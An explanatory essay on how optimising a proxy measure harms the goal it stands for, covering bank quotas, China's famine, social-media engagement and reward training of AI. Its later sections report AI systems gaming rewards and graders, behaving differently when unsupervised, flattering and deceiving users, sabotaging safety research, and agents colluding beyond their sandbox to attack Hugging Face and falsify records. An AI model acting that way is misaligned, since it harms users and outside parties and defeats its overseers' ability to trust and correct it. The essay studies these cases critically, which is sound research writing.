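The American bank Wells Fargo also rewarded a number that was easy to count. It wanted customers to use several of its products, so it set branch staff high sales quotas. In 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that employees had opened roughly 1.5 million deposit accounts and submitted applications for 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for such practices, and it later raised its estimate of suspect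 accounts to 3.5 million. In 2020 it paid $3 billion in a settlement with the Department of Justice and admitted that unrealistic sales goals had led thousands of employees to create accounts under false pretences or without consent.

An additional account is worth something to a bank if the customer uses it, but one the customer doesn't know about is worth almost nothing and may cost the bank a great deal once somebody finds out. Wells Fargo's quotas counted both equally. The bank's own investigators had warned of the problem by 2004, but the executives who could have lowered the quotas were proud of the sales figures. Like the managers who cut research to meet a quarterly forecast, they gave up long-term value to improve a figure that outsiders were watching.

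Wells Fargo almost certainly did worse than it would have without quotas. Many customers lost little money because most of the fake accounts had no fees. But some did pay fees or had their credit records damaged.

### Grain quotas and China's famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, nearly all of them in the countryside. The famine began during the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Communist Party leaders demanded enormous increases in grain and steel, and local officials competed to report record harvests. The government first announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes and later reduced the figure to about 200 million.

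Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, found that rural areas that grew more food per person had higher death rates than elsewhere during the famine. In normal years, their death rates were the same or lower. The harvest of 1959 was about 15% smaller than the one before, but on average villages still kept enough food to avoid a severe famine.

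Meng, Qian and Yared blame the way the state collected grain. It took a larger share from more productive regions, and it set the amount by the expected harvest without lowering it when the actual harvest was smaller.

Suppose a person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year, and the state plans to leave everyone 240. In a fertile region it expects a harvest of 400 kilograms per person, so it sets a quota of 160. In a poor region it expects 260 and sets a quota of 20. If both harvests are 15% below expectations, the fertile region grows 340 and keeps 180, which is not enough. The poor region grows 221 and keeps 201.

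This can happen without anyone lying. But if officials in the fertile region had forecast 450 to please their superiors, the quota would have been 210, leaving people with only 130 kilograms each. Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that inflexible procurement accounted for about a third to two fifths of the deaths.

Officials also had personal reasons to hand over too much grain. James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) studied provincial leaders who were alternate members of the party's Central Committee, one promotion away from full membership. These leaders took more grain from their provinces than full members did, presumably because they had more to gain by looking successful.

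Other causes were unrelated to measurement. The party had moved farmers off the land to make steel and dig canals, and collective farming had weakened their reasons to work. Wei Li and Dennis Yang (2005) attributed about 33% of the collapse in grain output to diverting resources from farming, and about 28% to procurement so heavy that it left farmers too hungry to work properly. Some places had bad weather, and China continued to export grain. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap, and Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against "rightists". After that, officials who reported shortages risked their careers and possibly their lives.

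The false reports and fixed quotas help explain how people could starve where food had been plentiful, but Goodhart's law doesn't fully account for the famine. Farmers didn't choose their targets or fake the harvest for money, and a government that cared more about their lives could have stopped collecting grain.

### When a metric replaces a value

The rat farmers of Hanoi never came to value the tails themselves, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that a measure can change what people value when they choose to follow it. He calls this *value capture*. *Value Capture* (2024) describes someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing. This person enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually as a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their reasoning.

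Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier. After a few months, he skips a swim because swimming doesn't add steps, and he is pleased with himself for walking 12,000 steps in a day on a sore knee. A student might go to university out of curiosity and end up choosing only courses where she expects high marks, and academics can do much the same with citations.

In ordinary gaming, people know the proxy and the goal are different. A nurse who moves a trolley into a hallway and calls it a bed presumably doesn't think she has helped the patient. But a person whose values have been captured no longer sees the difference, so he has no reason to object when the measure stops tracking the goal. If many people in an institution are like this, fewer are left who would notice the problem.

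Nguyen has also written about games, where he thinks simple goals are harmless and often delightful because we adopt them only for an evening. Step counts and citation scores are more troubling because we keep pursuing them. He especially worries that large institutions design their metrics to work the same way for everybody, so the metrics can't fit any particular person's life very well.

Simple numbers can also help people do things they already want to do. In 2007 Dena Bravata and colleagues reviewed studies of pedometers and found that, in the randomised trials, people who wore one walked about 2,500 more steps a day than people who didn't. Having a target, such as 10,000 steps, was an important predictor of walking more. Users' blood pressure also fell on average. For someone who has wanted to exercise for years but never started, "walk 3,000 more steps" is specific enough to act on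 this afternoon, unlike "be healthier".

However, in experiments published in 2016, Jordan Etkin found that people who measured how much they walked, read or coloured in did more of it but enjoyed it less, and tended to do less once the measuring stopped. This fits Nguyen's worry, although enjoying a walk less is much less serious than forgetting why one walks. His argument rests mainly on familiar examples, and nobody knows how often value capture happens or how long it lasts. For walking, at least, a simple target seems to help on average.

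### Attention platforms

Companies such as Meta and TikTok earn most of their money from advertising, so they want people to spend time on their platforms. They rank posts largely by predicted *engagement*, which includes clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Engagement is a convenient proxy for what users value, because a platform can measure it within seconds.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow tested what happens when people stop using Facebook. They recruited 2,743 users and asked how much money each would want to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. They then randomly chose some of those who would accept $102 or less and paid them to deactivate. This freed about an hour a day. People who deactivated knew less about the news and held less polarised views on political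 issues, and their reported wellbeing was about 0.09 standard deviations higher.

That is a small improvement. A much larger study around the 2020 election, with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, found even smaller improvements in emotional state, of roughly 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. In the first experiment, people also used Facebook less for weeks after they were free to return. But the typical participant had wanted about $100 to give it up for a month, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Facebook was simply bad for them.

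The main objection to blaming engagement is that people who use a product for an hour a day, and would want money to give it up, may simply like it. Nobody forces them to open the app, and an outsider who thinks they should be reading novels has no special knowledge of what is good for them.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether people use social media more than they want to. They gave about 2,000 Americans an app that could limit their own future phone use. The limits were voluntary and earned no money, but people who had the option to set them reduced their use of social media and similar apps by 16% on average. Someone who was already using these apps exactly as much as he wanted would have had no reason to do this. The researchers also estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though this figure, unlike the 16%, depends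 on their model of habit and self-control. Their finding fits Ainslie's view of addiction as a preference that is strongest when the reward is close.

People may also use a platform mainly because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students would need an average of about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks. But the same students would pay an average of about $28 to have most students at their university, themselves included, leave it. Their use of TikTok shows that they prefer using it to being left out, which doesn't mean they are glad it exists.

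Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm in February 2023. They showed each of 806 users the posts the algorithm had chosen for them, together with the latest posts from accounts they followed, and asked how they felt about each one. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest posts, and 46% were hostile towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. They did slightly prefer its choices overall, so engagement had some value as a proxy for what they wanted.

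Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have shown people more posts from their own side. What users say they want is also an imperfect proxy.

Courts and regulators have begun to consider whether designing for engagement can be unlawful. A young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child sued several companies, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms. The month before, the European Commission had reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive features, such as endless scrolling, broke European law. A verdict about one person is weak evidence of harm to the average user, but it could change what the companies measure, because harming users can now cost them money.

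### Where targets helped and where they harmed

Strong incentives don't by themselves explain the difference between these cases. Hospital managers could lose their jobs and Safelite's installers were paid by the windscreen, yet both groups mostly produced more of what their patients or customers needed. Strong incentives make it worthwhile to exploit whatever the measure leaves out. When the measure left out very little, as with windscreens, people had few options except to work faster. At Wells Fargo, an account opened without the customer's consent counted towards the quota just as a real one did, so raising the quota mainly produced more fake accounts.

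It also helps if the measure covers something people had neglected. For decades, English patients had waited too long, and almost everyone in the health service agreed this was bad. Propper and colleagues suggest that the targets gave staff a shared mission, and they note that the service was also getting more money at the time. A target that pushes an organisation back towards balance can do good even if it would eventually do harm.

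Checking helped when the checkers were independent. Chicago could catch cheats because it gave the test again and had nothing to gain from the original scores. In the Soviet Union, Bevan and Hood write, the bodies that supervised factories were judged by the same figures as the factories, so they tolerated or encouraged false reports. They worry that the British government, which wanted to announce shorter waits, was not looking very hard for gaming either.

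The people a bad target hurts are often the best check on it, provided they know about the harm and somebody has to listen. A driver with a leaking windscreen will complain the same week. A customer may not discover a bank account secretly opened in their name for years, and the villagers starving in 1959 knew what was wrong but couldn't safely say so.

We can't estimate from these cases how often targets fail. Researchers study hospitals because the data are good, and the Wells Fargo case is well known because it ended in scandal. A target that did a little good or a little harm is unlikely to have attracted attention.

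## Over-optimisation in AI systems trained by reward

Researchers can train an AI system on a proxy, stop at any point, and score it on a second measure that plays no part in the training. This is close to rerunning the English health service with slightly stronger targets to see where the harm begins, which nobody can do.

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. This is *reward hacking*, which means obtaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend and would not endorse. Anyone watching the boat could see the problem, but it is harder to see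 when the task is to give good advice or write reliable software.

### A score that rises and then falls

Because the people who build a chatbot have no formula for a good answer, they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. This works very well up to a point. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. But in an earlier experiment, OpenAI researchers kept optimising a model that wrote summaries, and people came to like its summaries less while the reward model's scores continued to rise.

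Tracing the whole curve would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to imitate it. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of the imitations and tracked the gold score.

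They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one that the imitation scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the results had moved from the starting model by a distance *d*. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much a set of probabilities has changed. If the gold score *R* starts at 0, the formulas that fitted best were

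*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how much the gold score gains from optimisation at first, β reflects how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down, and each method has its own values for both. For best-of-*n* the distance depends only on the number of answers, because *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values, the formula gives these results:

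| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers, and the decline after the peak is gentle. By this formula, someone would have to choose from about 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain. Choosing from 60,000 is therefore worse than stopping at the peak but much better than not optimising. Reinforcement learning can keep changing a model as long as training continues. By its formula, the gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started.

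Both formulas worked well within the range Gao and colleagues tested. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But neither formula should be relied on far outside the tested range.

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise, and α and β changed smoothly enough with size that Gao and colleagues could predict how high the gold score would get. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The language model's size mattered less than they had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

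That comparison covers only two sizes, and other work suggests that greater ability can worsen over-optimisation. In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on flawed rewards in simulations of tasks such as traffic control. More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, and in some cases the true reward fell sharply once the agents passed a certain level of ability. Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons of responses, and in 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found that these models also improve and then deteriorate.

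As Gao and colleagues point out, a falling gold score rules out the harmless kind of error, which follows a bell curve and is independent of quality. The fall is the clearest measurement supporting the third step of the argument, that pushing a proxy far enough harms what it leaves out. However, the gold model is itself a reward model trained on human comparisons. The experiment measures how a copy departs from the gold model, without testing how well the gold model matches people's judgements.

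### Small worlds with a hidden score

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied language models that take actions, whereas those in Gao's experiments only wrote answers. They tested the models on nine puzzles that AI researchers had designed in 2017 for simpler programs. Each puzzle is a small grid that the agent crosses one square at a time. The agent receives a reward, and the researchers keep a hidden score of how well it does what the designer wanted. In five of the puzzles, the reward and the hidden score differ.

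One of the five, Boat Race, is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent gets reward for entering arrow-marked squares in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress round the track. In another, Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a square where it loses points only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden score deducts those points either way.

Çağatan and Zhao first gave the puzzles to four existing models with no extra training. In Absent Supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. In Boat Race, it repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and back off, even though its written reasoning included a remark that it had been going back and forth. But a larger reasoning model from the Qwen family completed laps and got close to the highest hidden score. The Qwen model also did very well on a puzzle that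 tests whether an agent avoids a square that may switch it off, because it mistook the square for something to collect and walked straight onto it.

They then used reinforcement learning to train four smaller Qwen models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored close to the minimum on both the observed reward and the hidden score, with no gap between the two measures. In Boat Race, the two larger models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, whereas completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50. The untrained Qwen model that did complete laps had an observed reward of 24. Looping therefore earned almost as much observed reward as racing, and it was easier to find.

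In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Since 40 is roughly the maximum, the model was probably avoiding the penalty when the supervisor was present and taking the shortcut when it wasn't. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training widened the gap because the models settled on a rewarding shortcut before they discovered the safe route. Instructing the models to explore delayed this but didn't prevent it. Larger models, a longer memory of past moves and more detailed feedback on each step didn't prevent it either.

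The gap widened, but the largest model's hidden score in Absent Supervisor also rose well above its starting point. The result shows that optimising the observed reward achieved less than it could have, not that it was worse than doing nothing. The prompts also didn't say what the task was, so it is debatable whether the agents cheated. When Çağatan and Zhao told one untrained Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, which is still less than half of what the reasoning model achieved without being told.

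Getting the measure right didn't guarantee success. In a puzzle where the observed reward and the hidden score were identical, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, because drowning ended the episode and lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search for the goal. Reinforcement learning worked well in another puzzle where the reward and score were identical but the layout changed after training.

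### Rewarding what users like now

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

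A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

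The update did well on nearly every measure OpenAI checked before the launch. It generally scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Two days after the update reached everyone, it was clear something was wrong, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

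The thumbs-up used as a reward came too soon to show whether the advice was good, and it covered only what the user could judge. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested this kind of reward under controlled conditions. They started with a small language model that its developer had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with new ones.

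In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when they heard about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user should travel. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

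Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users doing so. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. As with the hospital targets, an average can hide serious harm to a small group.

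The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if even a small share of real people would give such ratings. Their most successful training looked only one or two exchanges ahead. Looking up to ten ahead didn't increase harmful behaviour much, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

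In the same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Participants had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems.

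### Cheating that spreads

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on language models and sorts reward hacks by what the model exploits. In the simplest hacks, the model exaggerates superficial features that raters tend to like, such as length or politeness. A model may also guess an answer and make up reasoning to go with it, or exploit the known biases of whatever grades its work. At the extreme, it tampers with the tests, tools or records that the grading depends on.

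Wang and colleagues expect models to move towards tampering as they become more capable. They also think a model that learns many small shortcuts may develop a more general habit of trying to satisfy the grader separately from doing the task. If so, training on a flawed reward could change behaviour in situations the reward never covered.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found evidence of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. One cheat was to make a program quit early so that the test recorded a success.

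As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways its training had not rewarded. It wrote about harmful goals of its own and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write software to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it carried out tasks.

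When the researchers told the model in some training runs that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Their explanation is that the model has learned from text written by people to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so when it learns to cheat against instructions, it also learns to act like the sort of character who would. They think permission to cheat breaks this association.

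This is another way a gain in the proxy can harm what the proxy leaves out. The sabotage of safety research came with a habit of cheating that training had strengthened. It didn't free resources for passing programming tests, and it wasn't an easy way to pass them. The study is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model how to cheat and deliberately chose tasks where cheating worked.

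### A test result that depends on how one counts cheating

Reward hacking also makes it harder to find out what a system can do. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

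METR could count these attempts as failures, as it usually does, leave them out, or count them as successes.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust measurements. It concluded from the model's other test results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That is probably right, but METR could no longer use this test to check it. This is close to what Strathern meant about a measure that becomes a target. METR adds that the wording of a task and its surrounding instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

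METR found the obvious cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company and had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, which might have taught it to hide its intentions. METR reasoned that if those practices revealed cheating and concealment, they would probably reveal worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

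Evidence of cheating can reassure people when they see it and worry them when it disappears, because a fall in detected cheating could mean either that OpenAI had fixed the problem or that the model had become better at hiding it. METR says that outsiders can't tell which from tests just before a release, and would need much deeper access to the company's systems to find out.

### The Hugging Face breach

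A month later, some of OpenAI's agents took their cheating outside the test. OpenAI had relaxed several models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, on an isolated computer with no internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

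The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and as they spent longer reasoning about a task, some tried increasingly risky ways to finish it.

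Within a few hours the agents had found a way to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a description of the test online and believed the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, alter it or falsify the records it might read. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The answers they already had would have passed, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

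METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on the motive. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning about the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, and that searching for particular solutions was another. The exact balance of motives is uncertain because METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to study and left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

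Either way, the incident is strong evidence that agents act on what they believe about a scorer, even when the belief is false. Højmark and colleagues had produced the same effect on purpose by giving copies of o3 different beliefs about their grader. But some of the Hugging Face agents risked failing their tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have had no reason to do that.

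OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack. During the run, the agents tried more and more often to find hidden files and evaluation code and to probe the limits of their tools, and training reinforced these attempts. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the breach. That caution is reasonable, because nobody trained a second copy of the model without the reinforced cheating for comparison.

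The agents' expected reward didn't account for any harm to Hugging Face. Some of them wrote that attacking another company was probably outside their task, but carried on. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, despite all their work on falsifying records. At least 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained false entries, but the entries they saw were small, easily noticed tests of the falsification method.

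### Harm that nobody notices

OpenAI said in its technical report on the breach, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed. It restored the old GPT-4o within days, and after the breach it strengthened its security and delayed some large training runs. So far, people have usually corrected the harm once they understood it. This is evidence against the fifth step of the argument, but only for harm that somebody has observed.

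Noticing a problem can also take much longer than fixing it. The agents left their first message for each other on 12 May, during training. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity later that month. When the messages and other traffic caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it restarted the tests without realising what the agents had been doing. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Replacing stolen credentials doesn't undo the copying of private data.

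Reports of reward hacking probably miss the subtle cases, and they may also make it look more common than it is. Çağatan and Zhao used puzzles with known loopholes, and the Hugging Face agents were taking a test in which breaking into software was the task. Cases where training by reward goes well attract little attention, as do workplace targets that work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. It says METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst. Without such records, nobody can work out how often a flawed reward leads to serious harm.

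The harms that people have caught appeared within days or months. A chatbot that left its users slightly worse at making their own decisions over ten years might get good ratings the whole time. OpenAI has said it will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but people who had slowly come to rely on the chatbot might still be satisfied.

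## Competition that rewards short-term gain

People usually fix a harmful target once they understand its effects, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Competition can prevent this, because a company that sees the harm, and knows its competitors see it too, may still lose business if it is the only one to stop. In the fourth step of the argument, competition both keeps up the pressure and removes those who hold back. These two mechanisms need different remedies.

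### Two firms and their safety budgets

Suppose two firms share a market worth 20 a year, and each can spend 4 on safety. If both spend it, each gets half the market and earns 10 − 4 = 6. A firm that cuts its safety spending saves the 4 and gets its products out sooner, so it takes 14 of the 20 if its rival doesn't cut too. But cutting makes accidents more likely, and an accident frightens customers away from both firms, so each firm loses 3 on average for every firm that cuts.

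| | B keeps spending | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps spending** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns −1, B earns 11 |
| **A cuts** | A earns 11, B earns −1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns 5 more by cutting, and the same is true of B. Both firms cut and earn 4, although both would rather have 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two managers could agree on every number in the table and still end up with 4 each if neither can trust the other to keep a promise not to cut.

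A fine of more than 5 for cutting would solve the problem. If each firm instead had to compensate its rival for accidents, a firm that cut would owe 3 and still be 2 better off, so firms would still cut.

Firms that compete year after year have another way out. Suppose each keeps spending for as long as the other does, but cuts for good once the other has cut. A firm that cheats then earns 11 once and 4 a year afterwards, instead of 6 every year. With a discount factor of γ per year, cheating doesn't pay if

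6/(1 − γ) ≥ 11 + 4γ/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be at least 5/7, or about 0.71. If the rival needs three years to notice, the cheat earns 11 in each of them, and γ must be at least 0.89. So rivalry does more damage when managers are impatient and when cuts are easy to hide. Patience doesn't guarantee a good result, though, because two patient firms that expect each other to cut will both do so.

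### Selection without choice

Now suppose that no firm compares payoffs or changes its behaviour. Half the firms in an industry skimp on safety and half don't. If the firms that skimp grow by 5% a year and the others by 3%, the firms that skimp will have 72% of the industry after fifty years and 87% after a hundred.

Persuading managers to care more about safety could change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. It does much less against selection, because the firms that listen keep shrinking. An agreement among existing firms may also fail if a newcomer can ignore it and outgrow them. But selection is slow when firms grow at similar rates, and a large company with plenty of cash can go for years without cutting safety before it suffers much. The dilemma and selection often work together, since managers who fear that their firm will disappear may cut safety now to prevent it.

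### Pastures with and without rules

The ecologist Garrett Hardin used both mechanisms in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), which described a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders share it, and an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but eats grass that was worth 3 to the ten herders together. The owner bears only a tenth of that loss, so he gains 0.7 by adding the cow, while the group loses 2. If all ten herders add a cow, each ends up 2 worse off. A single owner of the pasture would bear the whole loss, so he would not add the cow. But Clark showed for whales that even a sole owner may use up a stock if he is impatient enough.

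Hardin was mainly worried about population growth, and his argument there relied on selection. He thought asking people to have fewer children would fail in the long run, because people with a conscience would comply and leave fewer descendants than people without one. He concluded that people needed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Birth rates worldwide have fallen by about half since 1968, in most countries without anything like the coercion he proposed. Children don't simply inherit their parents' views about family size, and half a century is a short time for selection to work on people.

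The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people who share a resource behave in practice. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishermen drew lots for fishing sites and then moved along one site each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisherman who found somebody else at his site on his day had good reason to complain.

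The long-lasting commons that Ostrom studied shared several features. Everyone knew who could use the resource and where it ended. The rules suited local conditions, and most of the people who had to obey them could help to change them. Users watched each other or paid somebody to watch, and they punished a first offence lightly and later ones more heavily. They could settle disputes at little expense, and the government let them run their own affairs. Where the resource was large, small groups worked within bigger ones. Ostrom also described fisheries and irrigation systems that lacked most of these features and were failing. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found that the evidence mostly supported her list.

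Hardin eventually said he should have written about the *unmanaged* commons. This is a serious concession, because it means harm everyone can see doesn't have to continue just because each person gains from it. Ostrom's villages could also resist selection, since a greedy outsider had no right to bring in his cows and outgrow everyone else. But cows are easy to count, and the people who overgrazed a pasture went short of grass themselves. Firms, by contrast, can hide what they spend on safety, and much of the harm falls on people who have no part in making the rules. Rivals may also use agreements to raise prices, so most countries restrict such agreements.

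### What competition might remove

In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the general pattern in "Meditations on Moloch", named after a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. When people compete for one thing, some eventually find a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. They pull ahead, and the others copy them or drop out. Those who remain end up in about the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up. Alexander suggests that on an overcrowded island, rats that made art would die out because rats that spent the time looking for food would leave more descendants.

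Alexander doesn't claim that the world is already like this, because spare resources, physical limits, coordination and companies' need to please their customers all hold the process back. A coffee grower who sells bad coffee will lose his buyers, however fierce the competition. But if a new pesticide raises a grower's yield and slowly poisons people who don't know he uses it, competition will push every other grower to use it too. Alexander fears that new technology will weaken all these restraints.

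Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that niceness can win if we assume people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. Whether that is enough depends on who gets hurt. In the example of the two firms, a firm that cuts its spending gains 5 and its rival loses 7. A manager who gave other people's losses 5% of the weight of his own would count the rival's loss as 0.35 and still cut. But if cutting also did 200 of damage to the public, he would count that as 10 and keep spending. A little concern for others can therefore be enough to prevent harm that is large and widely spread, provided that a firm run by such a manager can survive.

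In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined minds that can copy themselves and redesign how they work. Humour, love and play all take time, so minds that gave them up might come to own nearly everything. Even consciousness could disappear if unconscious processes did the same work with fewer resources. Bostrom presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. He thought the only reliable way to prevent it would be a *singleton*, a single top-level authority over the whole world, which could decide what kinds of mind would flourish. This remedy is alarming because a singleton with bad aims would have no rivals to restrain it.

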